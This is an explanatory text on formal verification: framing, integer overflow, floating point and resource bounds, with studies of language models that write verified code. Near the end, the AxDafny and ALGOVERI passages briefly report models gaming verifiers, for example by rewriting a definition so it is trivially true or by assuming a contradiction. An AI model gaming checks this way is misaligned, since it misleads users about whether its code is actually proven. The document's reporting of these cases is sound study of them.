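Requiring disjoint memory can also be too strict. Kassios describes two iterators that traverse the same list. Both positions depend on the list, so they do not occupy separate memory. Dynamic frames can still prove that advancing one iterator does not move the other, but Kassios thought it unclear how the frame rule could. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg later devised a logic whose contracts list what a command may read, write and allocate. Its frame rule lets a command read memory that the preserved fact depends on.

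### Ownership and borrowing

Another approach is to restrict the program so that most of the disjointness holds automatically. In Spec#, a programmer marks the fields that hold an object's internal parts, and the object then owns those parts. *Specification and Verification* gives the example of a stereo that owns its two speakers. No other stereo can share them, and code can generally modify a speaker only through its stereo. Unless its contract states otherwise, a method may change the fields of its own object and anything that object owns, directly or indirectly. A client can therefore rely on the stereo's `Volume()` without knowing that the speakers exist.

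Rust enforces a form of ownership in the compiler. Its function signatures act as coarse frame conditions:

```
fn contains(a: &[i32], key: i32) -> bool
fn contains(a: &mut [i32], key: i32) -> bool
```

With `&[i32]` the function borrows the array for reading, and the compiler rejects any attempt to sort it in place. With `&mut [i32]` the function may sort the array, and no other code can read or write it until the borrow ends. If the caller holds another mutable array `b`, the compiler has already ensured that `b` does not overlap an exclusively borrowed `a`. Verifiers for Rust such as Verus and Creusot build on these guarantees, so their users rarely have to prove disjointness themselves. But `&mut`, like `modifies a`, only gives permission to change the array. The function may still leave anything in it unless a postcondition relates the final contents to the original ones.

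The guarantees depend on code that the compiler does not fully check. Rust programs can use blocks marked `unsafe`, in which the programmer takes responsibility for operations such as following raw pointers. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the standard library and another 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. It describes a public campaign to prove the library free of undefined behavior, meaning operations for which the language gives no guarantees. A tool called Kani automatically verified 11,970 functions against the kinds of undefined behavior it can detect, but it cannot detect violations of Rust's aliasing rules, on which framing depends. Another tool in the campaign, VeriFast, checks those rules using separation logic, but contributors had written only a little over 50 VeriFast proofs in the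 first sixteen months.

### The burden of framing

The Spec# team, which set out in 2003 to bring verification to ordinary C# programmers, reports in its retrospective that framing caused difficulties, including in loops. A loop invariant has to state what the loop leaves unchanged as well as what it achieves. The team describes the statement of what stays unchanged as the "biggest" part of the invariant and one that no user would want to write. Spec# therefore checked every write to an object against the method's frame, and could then add the frame to each loop invariant automatically. As a result, many loops needed no handwritten invariant, especially in methods without postconditions.

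Spec# could also check contracts while a program ran, so programmers could benefit from them before attempting a proof. The team left frame conditions out of these run-time checks because checking them added too much overhead. A programmer who used only the run-time checks would therefore get no warning if a `Contains` method sorted its caller's array.

The ownership rules suited objects made of private parts, like the stereo, and kept those contracts short. For more complex patterns the rules could be too restrictive, and the team lost one Microsoft programmer who had been eagerly trying to verify a large body of code. Others found the rules hard to learn and did not know how to respond to some error messages. The team made this worse by repeatedly changing the rules and terminology. Kassios had criticized the same approach for requiring a class to know about every class that shares its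 objects, which is impossible for a library that nobody can revise. Dynamic frames avoid this requirement, but Kassios acknowledges that the added freedom can make specifications verbose, and suggests shorthand for the common cases.

Separation logic also adds specification work. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran et al., 2026) includes a C function that appends a node to a linked list. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of auxiliary specification, much of it to tell VeriFast when to unfold and refold the definition of a list. The loop invariant has to account for the nodes already passed, the current node and the nodes still ahead.

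Language models can write such annotations, but when Fan and colleagues tested three models that have since been overtaken (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 303 C functions, the models' code verified only 31.4% of the time. The rate was 24.6% when the input described the function's behavior in English, and 39.9% when it included formal contracts with details such as which memory was allocated. Fan and colleagues also repaired a sample of the failures by hand, and traced 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of the verifier, including its syntax and how it reasons about memory, rather than to faulty logic.

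## Mathematical integers and machine arithmetic

A version of `Contains` can sort a copy of the array and binary search it without changing the caller's data, and a proof over the integers can show that its answers are correct. The compiled program may still crash on a large array, because `+` in the proof adds unbounded integers, while `+` in the machine adds fixed-width ones. The largest signed 32-bit integer is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647.

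### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search keeps two indices, `lo` and `hi`, around the part of a sorted array where the key could still be. Each pass checks the middle element, at `(lo + hi) / 2`, and discards the half that cannot contain the key. The correctness proof requires the midpoint to lie between `lo` and `hi`, which is true of any rounded-down average of the two if they are mathematical integers.

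Suppose the array has 1.6 billion elements and the key is near the end:

```
                     over the integers       in 32 bits
pass 1   lo                      0                    0
         hi          1,599,999,999        1,599,999,999
         lo + hi     1,599,999,999        1,599,999,999
         midpoint      799,999,999          799,999,999
pass 2   lo            800,000,000          800,000,000
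         hi          1,599,999,999        1,599,999,999
         lo + hi     2,399,999,999       -1,894,967,297
         midpoint    1,199,999,999         -947,483,648
```

On the second pass, the sum exceeds the limit and becomes negative, so the array index is also negative and Java throws an exception. A key in the first half doesn't cause an overflow, because `hi` drops below 800 million on the first pass and later sums stay under the limit.

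The usual fix is `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. The difference and the final result are both at most `hi`, so no step overflows. On the second pass, the formula gives 800,000,000 + 399,999,999, the correct midpoint.

The binary search that Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program, as his post *Extra, Extra* (2006) explains. Jon Bentley had tested the binary search in *Programming Pearls* (1986) and proved it correct, but it had the same bug. Arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable at the time. The bug also affects mergesort and other algorithms that split a range in two.

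Bloch concluded that programmers must test programs as well as prove them correct. Bentley did test, but his proof assumed that machine addition behaves like mathematical addition. He described the faulty line as setting the midpoint to the average of the two indices, which is not true of 32-bit integers when the sum overflows. A proof that uses machine addition fails at that line. *Binary Search Variants* (2026) reports this result in Dafny, which rejected a search with the overflowing midpoint and verified one with the safe calculation.

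The first repair for C was wrong too. Bloch suggested adding the indices and then converting the sum to an unsigned number, but the addition overflows before the conversion, and the C standard does not define the result. Four days later, *Binary Searches and Mergesorts Still Broken?* (2006) objected that the fix did not address the root of the problem. In 2008, after Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed out what the standard says, Bloch corrected the post so that the code converts each index before adding.

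### Four kinds of overflow

What an overflow does depends on the language, and sometimes on the compiler's settings.

| Behavior | Result of adding 1 to 2^31 − 1 | Where it occurs | What a proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wraparound | −2^31 | Java's `int` | The postcondition holds for the wrapped result |
| Undefined behavior | Anything | Signed integers in C | No signed operation overflows |
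| Trapping | The program stops | Rust's debug builds | No operation overflows, if the program must not crash |
| Saturation | 2^31 − 1 | Many signal processors | The postcondition holds for the capped result |

Wraparound gives every operation a definite result, and hash functions and ciphers rely on it. But a proof then cannot assume even that x + 1 > x. Undefined behavior is worse, because a single overflow removes every guarantee about the run. A C compiler may assume that signed overflow never happens and delete a check such as `if (x + 1 < x)` that the programmer wrote to detect it.

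A proof over the integers needs the least change when overflow traps. If the program returns, none of its sums overflowed, so a proof of partial correctness still applies, and we only have to show that the program never traps. Rust traps in debug builds and wraps in release builds. *RustyDL* (2026), a logic for proving Rust programs correct, follows the debug behavior. Its rule for adding two unsigned 32-bit numbers splits the proof into a case where the sum is in range and a case where the program panics, and the proof has to rule out the panic. The result then also holds for the release build, because the two builds treat integers differently only when an operation overflows.

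With saturation, the faulty binary search never crashes. On the second pass above, the sum stops at 2,147,483,647 and the midpoint is 1,073,741,823, which is still between `lo` and `hi`. If the key lies further right, `lo` becomes 1,073,741,824. The next sum stops at the same limit and gives the same midpoint, so `lo` doesn't change and the search runs forever.

### Three ways to specify machine integers

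One approach gives each variable a type with limits and requires a proof, at every operation, that the result stays within them. In Dafny a programmer can declare:

```
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000
```

If `lo` and `hi` have this type, Dafny requires a proof that `lo + hi` is below 2^31, and the loop invariant does not imply that. The programmer can fix the expression or add a precondition that the array has at most 2^30 elements, which every caller must then prove.

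In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) use bounded types to verify Rust code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Their tool Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where an unsigned 32-bit number becomes a natural number no greater than 2^32 − 1 and each arithmetic step can fail. One of their examples computes x mod 3329, for x below 6658, without dividing. It multiplies x by 1,290,168 (2^32/3329, rounded up), shifts the product right by 32 bits to get a quotient, and subtracts 3329 times the quotient from x. The proof must show that both products fit in 64 bits and that the subtraction does not go below zero, which Lean does automatically. The first product can be too large for 32 bits, since x = 6657 gives about 8.6 billion.

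The products are easy to bound, but the subtraction is safe only if the quotient is not too large, and that is already a good part of the correctness argument. So the obligations are not always a cheap addition to a functional proof, though many of them are. Sharma (2019), in *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow*, added overflow checks to an existing verifier and reran it on 106 programs, about 14,000 lines in all, that automated provers had already verified. The checks found 43 overflows and raised one false alarm, and total running time rose from 329 to 394 seconds. One of Sharma's illustrations is a function that returns `n + 1` under the precondition n ≥ 0. Its contract is provable over the integers and false for the largest machine integer. (Overflows have also turned up in Lean's own memory allocator and in a message counter in the encryption library hpke-rs.)

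Bit-vector semantics suits code that overflows on purpose. It treats a number as a row of 32 or 64 bits and each operation as a circuit on those bits, which a solver can analyze exactly. Ho and colleagues found a bug in code of this sort, in a Rust implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. The function compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers and must return a byte of all ones if they are equal and zero otherwise:

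1. It combines the differing bits of every pair of elements into one number, `diff`, which is 0 exactly when the arrays are equal.
2. It subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic with wraparound. If `diff` is 0, the result is 32 ones. Otherwise the result is below 2^16.
3. It shifts the result right and keeps the lowest byte.

The code shifted by 8 places instead of the correct 16. If `diff` is 65,535, this leaves the lowest byte all ones, and the function reports two different arrays as equal. As a result, decryption could return a value that depended on the secret even after its internal check had failed. Banning all overflow would not have helped, because the correct version overflows too.

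For short code like this, bit-vector proofs need little or no human work. They need much more computation for wide multiplications, whose circuits are large, and they are awkward for claims about arrays of arbitrary length. Ho and colleagues therefore wrote tools that convert a proof goal between machine integers, natural numbers and bit-vectors, so each part of a proof can use whichever form is easiest.

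One can also prove the algorithm correct over the integers and then prove separately that every value stays in range. *HELIX* (2026), a verified compiler for control systems, uses unbounded natural numbers for loop indices and vector sizes in one intermediate language and machine integers in another. The aim is to prove that the two always match exactly. Separating the proofs keeps range conditions out of the main one, which helps most when the mathematics is difficult, but it requires a second proof about the same variables.

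Without that second proof, the first can mislead. *IRONPROOF* (2026) translates COBOL programs into Python and checks that the two versions are equivalent over unbounded integers. A COBOL field declared with two digits holds only 0 to 99. One test program assigns a sum of 105 to such a field, and COBOL truncates the value while Python keeps it. The equivalence check does not model truncation, so a separate range check is needed to find these cases.

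Machine integers may also make verified code harder for language models to write. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, all now out of date, formal specifications and asked for verified programs. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82% in Dafny, where numbers were generally mathematical integers, but only 44% in Verus, which uses Rust's machine types. Bursuc and colleagues name overflow as one probable cause. They also mention that Verus is newer and that the translated tasks often mixed up its types, so the gap does not show how much difficulty overflow proofs add.

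### The size of a Java list

Java's standard library has included `LinkedList` since 1998. In *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019) set out to verify the class with KeY, a Java verifier that can model overflow exactly as Java defines it. They translated the class's English documentation into formal contracts and tried to prove that the code met them. When a proof failed, they refined the contract or looked for a bug.

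Hiep and colleagues found that the class keeps its length in a 32-bit field, `size`, and adds 1 for each new element without checking the limit. After 2^31 additions, `size` is −2,147,483,648. The documentation requires `size()` to return 2^31 − 1 for any list longer than that, but the code lets the value wrap around. They concluded that 22 of the 25 methods in Java's general `List` interface no longer work on such a list.

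Tests on machines with up to 172 gigabytes of memory confirmed this. Just past the limit, sorting the list or reading its first element throws an exception. At 2^32 elements the failures become silent. `size` is back to 0, so `isEmpty()` returns true for a list of more than four billion elements. The last element's index wraps to −1, which is also the code for "not found", so `contains` returns false for an element that is in the list. This violates the postcondition this class shares with `Contains`, and a proof over the integers would not have revealed it.

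Wider indices would have broken existing programs, because the `List` interface itself uses 32-bit integers. Hiep and colleagues instead wrote a version that throws an exception before `size` can overflow, and verified that. Their invariant begins:

```
nodeList.length == size && nodeList.length <= Integer.MAX_VALUE
```

Here `nodeList` is a sequence that exists only in the proof, and its length is an unbounded integer. The equality can hold only while that length fits in the 32-bit `size` field, so proving that every method preserves the invariant also proves that `size` never overflows.

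The project took about seven person-months, nearly all of it spent finding the right specifications. Once those were complete, the proofs took about a week. In their extended paper (2022), Hiep and colleagues call the division between functional and non-functional requirements a false dichotomy. They set out only to show that nothing overflows, but to do so they had to specify how the nodes of the list are linked.

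Oracle accepted that `LinkedList` violated its specification but did not consider this a security problem, since an attacker would have to add billions of elements unnoticed. Hiep and colleagues replied that an attacker who can run code on a machine with a large memory could realistically do this. A report in OpenJDK's bug tracker describes the same overflow and proposes a hard limit on list length. *Negative size() in LinkedBlockingDeque* (Kabutz, 2025) reports that `LinkedList` still returned negative sizes in September 2025. Kabutz had fixed a similar overflow in another Java collection by changing one variable from 32 to 64 bits.

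### Real numbers and rounding

If a proof shows that every integer stays in range, machine arithmetic matches mathematical arithmetic, because in-range machine addition is exact. A range proof is not enough for floating-point numbers, because ordinary operations on them can round. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so near 10^16 it can represent only even integers.

A function that adds up a floating-point array holding 10^16 followed by a thousand ones can return different totals depending on the order of addition. From left to right, the first sum is 10^16 + 1, which lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back to 10^16. The same thing happens at every step, so the total is 10^16. From right to left, the ones first add up to 1,000, and the total is 10^16 + 1,000. If the contract requires the result to equal the sum of the elements, both loops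 can be proved correct over the real numbers, where the order of addition does not matter. On the machine, only the right-to-left loop meets the contract, and a compiler setting that permits reordering can turn it into a loop that does not.

Rounding can prevent termination. In real arithmetic, a loop that starts at 10^16 and adds 1 until it reaches 10^16 + 2 finishes in two passes, but in floating point it never finishes.

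A contract can allow for rounding by bounding the error. For n numbers added in any order, the standard bound is roughly (n − 1) × 2^−53 times the sum of their absolute values. In the example, the bound is about 1,110 and the actual error is 1,000. Such a contract is weak, but the caller knows how far off the answer can be. Alternatively, a contract can specify the exact sequence of rounded operations, which allows only one result but doesn't specify how close it is to the true sum.

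Floating-point equality also needs care, because the format includes a value called NaN, for "not a number", which does not equal itself. A floating-point `Contains` that compares elements with `==` will therefore never find a NaN, even when the array contains one. Whether this violates the contract depends on which equality the contract uses.

Tool support for floating point came late. *Deductive Verification of Floating-Point Java Programs in KeY* (2021) describes the first automated floating-point support in a deductive verifier for Java. KeY passes some of the arithmetic to external solvers and uses axioms for functions such as sine, which those solvers do not handle.

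## Time and memory bounds

A proof that every index in `Contains` stays in range does not limit how often the method reads the array. The version that searches the whole array again for every element makes a trillion comparisons on a million elements and still meets the contract.

### Why a postcondition cannot mention cost

In Lean's logic, two functions that return the same result for every input are equal, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. Merge sort and bubble sort on lists of integers are therefore provably the same function. On a million elements, merge sort needs up to about 20 million comparisons and bubble sort about 500 billion. "Makes at most 20 million comparisons" can't be a property of the function, because it would then have to hold for both sorts or for neither. Running time and memory use depend on the program text and how a machine executes it, and a theorem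 about the function refers to neither.

To state a bound, the program has to produce its cost as data, as it does with Hehner's time variable. In Dafny a programmer can add a ghost result, which the compiler erases:

```
method Contains(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (found: bool, ghost steps: nat)
  ensures found <==> exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == key
  ensures steps <= a.Length
{
  var i := 0;
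  steps := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length && steps == i
    invariant !exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == key
  {
    steps := steps + 1;
    if a[i] == key { return true, steps; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return false, steps;
}
```

This proves that the loop makes at most one pass per element, provided that `steps` counts every pass, which Dafny does not check. A programmer who leaves out the line that adds 1 can still prove `steps <= a.Length`, even if the code searches the array a million times, because `steps` stays at 0.

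A cost model sets how much time or memory each step of a program counts for. It applies to every program alike, so programmers don't choose these amounts themselves. It might count 1 for each function call, or the exact number of bytes that each call puts on the stack. A bound covers only what its cost model counts. For example, insertion sort can use binary search to find each position, which takes only about n log n comparisons, but it still moves elements about n²/4 times on average, so a cost model that counts only comparisons would make it look fast.

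### Time credits

Separation logic offers a neat way to keep the count, because it already treats memory as something that code owns and can hand over. Atkey proposed in 2010 that it could treat the right to consume a resource in the same way. When the resource is time, the assertion $n stands for n time credits, and it follows these rules:

- $(m + n) is equivalent to $m * $n, so code can split its credits and pass some of them to a function it calls.
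- $1 is not equivalent to $1 * $1, so a proof cannot duplicate a credit. No other rule creates credits either.
- Each step that the cost model charges for uses up one credit.

Suppose the cost model charges for each pass through a loop, and write `pay` for the charge. In `Contains`, with n the length of the array, the loop invariant includes $(n − i), one credit for each element not yet examined. A pass starts with i < n, so at least one credit is available:

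```
1.  {$1}  pay  {emp}                                  cost model
2.  {$1 * $(n-i-1)}  pay  {$(n-i-1)}                  frame, R is $(n-i-1)
3.  {$(n-i)}  pay  {$(n-i-1)}                         2, joining the credits
4.  {$(n-i-1)}  i := i + 1  {$(n-i)}                  assignment
5.  {$(n-i)}  pay; i := i + 1  {$(n-i)}               3 then 4
```

Here `emp` means that nothing is left. Line 5 shows that a pass preserves the invariant. The loop starts with i = 0, so the whole method needs n credits:

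```
{array(a, n) * $n}  Contains(a, key)  {array(a, n) and found is correct}
```

Each pass consumes one of the n credits, so the loop can make at most n passes. This also proves that the loop terminates, with the number of remaining credits as the termination measure. The version that searches the array again for every element would need n² credits, so its proof fails with only n.

### Union-find

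Charguéraud and Pottier applied time credits to union-find, first in 2015 and then in a longer paper, *Verifying the Correctness and Amortized Complexity of a Union-Find Implementation in Separation Logic with Time Credits*. Union-find tracks which elements belong to the same group. Each group is a tree in which elements point to their parents, and the element at the top represents the group. `find` follows the pointers from an element to its representative, and `union` merges two groups by making one representative point to the other.

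Two refinements make union-find fast. `union` puts the shallower tree under the deeper one, judging depth by a number called the rank. `find` makes every element on the path it has followed point directly to the representative, which is called path compression. The code is only a few lines long, but analysing its running time is famously difficult. A single `find` may have to follow a long path, but it shortens that path, so later operations are faster.

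Amortized analysis deals with this by bounding the total time of any sequence of operations rather than the time of each one. It assigns the data structure a potential, a number that measures how much slow work could still lie ahead. The analysis counts each fast operation as taking slightly longer than it does and adds the difference to the potential. A slow operation lowers the potential, which offsets its extra time. With time credits, the potential is a stock of credits that belongs to the data structure.

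Charguéraud and Pottier wrote the code in OCaml and the proof in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. In simplified form, their contract for `find` is:

```
{UF(D, R) * $(c·α(n) + d)}  find x  {UF(D, R) and the result is R(x)}
```

D is the set of elements, n is its size, R gives each element's representative, and c and d are constants. The predicate UF describes the trees in memory and owns the stored credits, and it hides both from the caller. If the path is long, the stored credits cover most of the steps along it, and the new, flatter tree needs fewer of them. The caller supplies O(α(n)) credits, where α is the inverse of Ackermann's function. α(n) grows without limit, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any n that could fit in a computer.

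In Charguéraud and Pottier's cost model, function calls consume credits. Compiled code should execute only a bounded number of machine instructions between calls, so the running time should be at most a constant times the number of credits. The proof covers neither this assumption about the OCaml compiler nor the time the garbage collector takes to reclaim memory.

In other languages the assumption can fail in less obvious ways. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an example in Lean. In Lean's logic, a function that changes an array element returns a new array. The runtime changes the old array in place if nothing else refers to it, and otherwise copies it. If a loop keeps a reference to the current array on each pass, n updates copy n² elements. A cost model that counts each update as one step would leave out this copying, and Lean's type system does not warn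 the programmer about it. ImperialViolet calls this "a bit of a sharp edge", since a minor edit can ruin a program's performance without affecting any theorem about its results.

### Finding the potential automatically

The union-find proof took experts a lot of manual work, but for many simpler programs a tool can find the potential. Hofmann and Jost showed in 2003 how to do this for linear bounds on memory. Hoffmann and colleagues later extended the approach to polynomial bounds and implemented it in a tool called Resource Aware ML.

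Insertion sort shows how it works. It sorts a list by removing the first element, sorting the rest, and inserting the removed element in its place. Inserting into a sorted list of n − 1 elements takes at most n − 1 comparisons. The analysis starts with a potential function whose coefficients p and q are unknown:

```
Φ(n) = p·n + q·n(n-1)/2
```

The potential of the whole list has to pay for sorting the rest and for the insertion:

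```
Φ(n) ≥ Φ(n-1) + (n-1)
```

The difference Φ(n) − Φ(n−1) is p + q(n−1), so the condition holds for every n if p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 1. The smallest solution is p = 0 and q = 1, which gives a bound of n(n−1)/2 comparisons. The bound is exact because a list in the worst order needs that many.

The conditions on p and q are linear, even though the bound is quadratic, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can find the coefficients for a whole program at once, and nobody has to guess an invariant. However, the analysis considers only potentials of a fixed form. With polynomials it cannot express the logarithmic bound of binary search, let alone α(n), and it finds no bound for some programs that have one. Any bound it does report is correct for the cost model.

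### Bytes of stack and cycles of a processor

A program on a small embedded device has a fixed amount of stack, the memory that holds the local data of every call in progress. A bound on the number of nested calls is not enough to show that the program will fit in its stack, because the compiler decides how many bytes each call needs.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, did not originally settle it either. Its theorem says that the compiled program behaves as the source program allows, but in a model where the stack never runs out. Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues closed this gap in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs* (2014). They proceed in three steps:

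1. The proof about the C source gives a bound in terms of unknown frame sizes, where M(f) is the number of bytes that a call to f needs. If `main` calls f and then g, and f calls h, the bound is M(main) + max(M(f) + M(h), M(g)).
2. The modified compiler preserves the record of calls and returns that determines the bound. Carbonneaux and colleagues proved this in Coq.
3. The compiler then supplies the frame sizes. If they are 32 bytes for `main`, 48 for f, 16 for h and 80 for g, the program needs 32 + max(64, 80) = 112 bytes.

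For programs without recursion, a verified analyzer derives the bound automatically. Recursive functions need a manual proof, in a version of Hoare logic whose assertions evaluate to numbers of bytes instead of true or false. The result applies to the assembly code, so unlike the union-find bound, it does not depend on an informal assumption about the compiler. It still assumes that the operating system provides the 112 bytes, that nothing else uses the same stack, and that the processor behaves as CompCert models it.

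Time bounds are harder to translate to the machine level, because the same instruction can take one cycle or a hundred, depending on whether its data is in the cache. Worst-case execution time analysis therefore starts from the compiled binary. It reconstructs the possible paths through the code, bounds the number of iterations of each loop, uses a model of the pipeline and caches to bound the time for each sequence of instructions, and then computes the slowest path.

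Blackham, Shi and colleagues analysed the timing of the seL4 kernel in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011). seL4's existing proof of functional correctness did not limit how long an interrupt might have to wait while the kernel was busy. The wait matters as much as the response in a system that must respond to a sensor on time. Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012) then redesigned some of the slowest operations, for example by allowing interrupts while the kernel clears memory for a new object. They estimated that this kind of kernel could achieve worst-case latencies of tens to hundreds of thousands of cycles, compared with tens or hundreds of cycles for many real-time kernels that accept interrupts at almost any point.

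The functional proof helped with timing. A binary often lacks the information needed to bound its loops, such as an object's maximum size. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2016) used an existing framework that relates the seL4 binary to its C source. This let them draw on facts about the source, and they determined all the kernel's loop bounds automatically.

These bounds assume nothing about the compiler, since the analysis works on the compiler's output, but they depend heavily on the hardware model. The cycle counts hold for one processor, and only if its timing matches the model. In his introduction to seL4 (2020), Heiser explains that the analysis covers an older generation of Arm processors because Arm stopped publishing the worst-case instruction timings that the analysis needs. The same method would work for newer chips if those timings were available.

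### What big-O leaves out

Library documentation usually describes resource use in big-O notation. A running time is O(n) if, for all large enough n, it is at most some constant times n. Because the notation leaves the constant open, a contract that promises O(n) still holds if a new version of the library needs 3n + 1 credits instead of 2n + 3. If the contract had promised exactly 2n + 3, every proof that relied on that figure would break.

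A `Contains` that counts to 10^100 before it looks at the array is also O(n), because 10^100 does not depend on n. A big-O bound therefore does not exclude the useless programs that a termination proof alone allows. If the contract limits the length of the array to 2^31 − 1, as Java does, a big-O bound excludes no terminating program at all. There are only finitely many lengths, so the longest running time over all of them is a constant, and the trillion-comparison version is O(1) as long as it terminates.

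Proofs that use big-O can contain errors that are easy to miss. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, Guéneau, Charguéraud and Pottier (2018) give the example of a function that calls itself on n − 1 until n reaches 0. It takes time proportional to n, but a faulty induction appears to show that it takes constant time. For n = 0 the time is O(1). For larger n, the call itself takes O(1) and, by the induction hypothesis, the rest takes O(1), so the total is O(1). The mistake is that each O(1) may hide a different constant, and the constant grows by a fixed amount at every step. Guéneau and colleagues avoid it by requiring a single function that bounds the running time for all n. The proof must establish this bound before it can show that the bound is O(n).

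A concrete number of credits would show that the program that counts to 10^100 takes too many steps to be practical, but it would not give the running time in seconds. Only proofs like those done for seL4, which cover a particular binary on a particular chip, come close to guaranteeing an answer within a second. In other cases, a proof can usefully establish how running time grows with the input, and a benchmark can measure the constant factor.

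### Verified programs that run out of time

Time and memory bounds matter partly because people and models may not write reasonably efficient code unless the contract requires it. Among the competition programs from Breen and colleagues, only 38 of the 127 verified solutions passed the tests, and the other 89 ran out of time or memory. The pass rate was 43% for the easy problems and 12% for the medium ones, where an obvious method is less likely to be fast enough.

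AxDafny, the agent that wrote them, had up to 20 attempts at each problem. After each attempt, it received the verifier's error messages and the objections of a second model that looked for cheating, such as a definition rewritten to be trivially true. Neither kind of feedback concerned speed. The slow solution also often has the shortest proof. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in an array. A program can try every start and every end, and its invariants are easy to write because the loops mirror the "for all" in the contract. With 100,000 numbers, that program checks about five billion runs. The fast method passes through the array once, but its proof needs an additional invariant about the best run ending at the current position.

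Dafny's slow translation to Python, which the tests ran on, contributed to the failures along with slow algorithms. Breen and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing some of the translation's components, but they did not eliminate it, so an efficient algorithm could still have missed a time limit. Putting known fast solutions through the same translation would show how often that happens. Until someone does this, the 89 failures are good evidence that verified programs can be unusable, but weaker evidence about how often the model chose a bad algorithm.

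*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verified programs used the algorithm they were supposed to. Its benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, each with equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The prompt names the algorithm to implement, but the contract describes only the result, so a bubble sort satisfies the contract for merge sort. The paper therefore used a language model to check whether each program the verifier accepted implemented the requested algorithm.

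| Model and language | Verified | Also passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, Dafny | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, Verus | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini-3 Flash, Lean | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Dafny | 49.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Lean | 23.4% | 11.7% |

For Gemini-3 Flash in Dafny, the filter removed 12 of 43 verified programs, but not all of them were slow. The filter also caught cheating in proofs, such as telling the verifier to assume a contradiction, and it could reject a program for using a different algorithm that was just as fast. Zhao and colleagues do not give separate totals for cheating and substituted algorithms, so the drop of 15 percentage points is not a measure of inefficiency. Newer models have also replaced both models.

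One of the substitutions they mention is union-find without path compression. Path compression changes only the pointers inside the trees, never an element's representative, so no contract about representatives can require it. How much slower the code runs without it depends on how `union` links the trees. If `union` still puts the shallower tree under the deeper one, a `find` among a million elements follows at most about 20 pointers, which many users would never notice. If `union` ignores depth, a `find` may follow nearly a million. Neither version satisfies Charguéraud and Pottier's contract, because neither can run `find` within O(α(n)) credits.

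### A verified decompressor and its memory

Compression software shows what can happen when a contract omits memory use. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from the developers of Lean, describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, into Lean with little human guidance. The result, lean-zip, passed zlib's test suite. Its main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data, at every compression level, for any input smaller than a gibibyte (2^30 bytes).

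This round-trip theorem sets no bounds on time, memory or the size of the compressed data, so on its own it would accept a compressor that stored everything uncompressed. It also covers only compressed data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, although people mostly run decompressors on files from somebody else.

The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with such files. The post's author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew to be verified. The agent then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that generate malformed inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours they ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it, but no memory errors in the verified code, such as a read beyond the end of an array. That is impressive compared with the record of C decompressors,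 though it is partly due to Lean, which checks array accesses in unverified programs too.

The crashes came from two faults, both outside the proofs:

- The archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems, trusted the compressed size stated in a file's header. A ZIP file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes. The parser then asked for that much memory, and the program crashed. The ordinary `unzip` tool compares the stated size with the size of the file first.
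- Lean's runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, calculated the size of a new byte array as 24 + n in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read data into them as if there were room for n, overwriting whatever came next.

The second fault is an ordinary integer overflow in C++ code that no Lean proof covers. Version 4.29.1 of Lean, released on April 14, fixed it (Lean, 2026). A request of that size now produces an out-of-memory error, and similar overflows on related code paths now cause a crash. The fix makes such a file much less dangerous, but a program that uses the stated size without checking it will still fail.

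A proof of the same kind for the archive parser would not necessarily have caught the first fault. A round-trip theorem for archives would guarantee that extracting an archive returns the files that went into it. A correct archiver never writes a false size, so the theorem would not apply to the file that caused the crash. To rule out the crash, the parser needs a contract that covers arbitrary input and limits the memory it may request, for example to the size of the file plus a constant.

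The main theorem later changed. In slides dated May 8, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, still gave the limit of a gibibyte. Slides from June, published by Lean, have a parameter called `maxOutputSize` instead. Written in ordinary notation, with d for the data and m for `maxOutputSize`, the two versions are:

```
old:  size(d) < 2^30  implies  decompress(compress(d, level)) = ok d
new:  size(d) ≤ m     implies  decompress(compress(d, level), m) = ok d
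```

According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the old limit was a by-product of the proof, because it bounded the "fuel" that the AI had used. It had nothing to do with protecting memory. Fuel is a number that a recursive function reduces at each call. The function stops at 0 even if it hasn't finished, which makes termination easy to prove. The theorem then has to show that the fuel suffices, and the AI chose a limit for which it did. The essay predicted that such limits would disappear as tools improved, and this one has. The new theorem covers data of any size if the caller sets m high enough.

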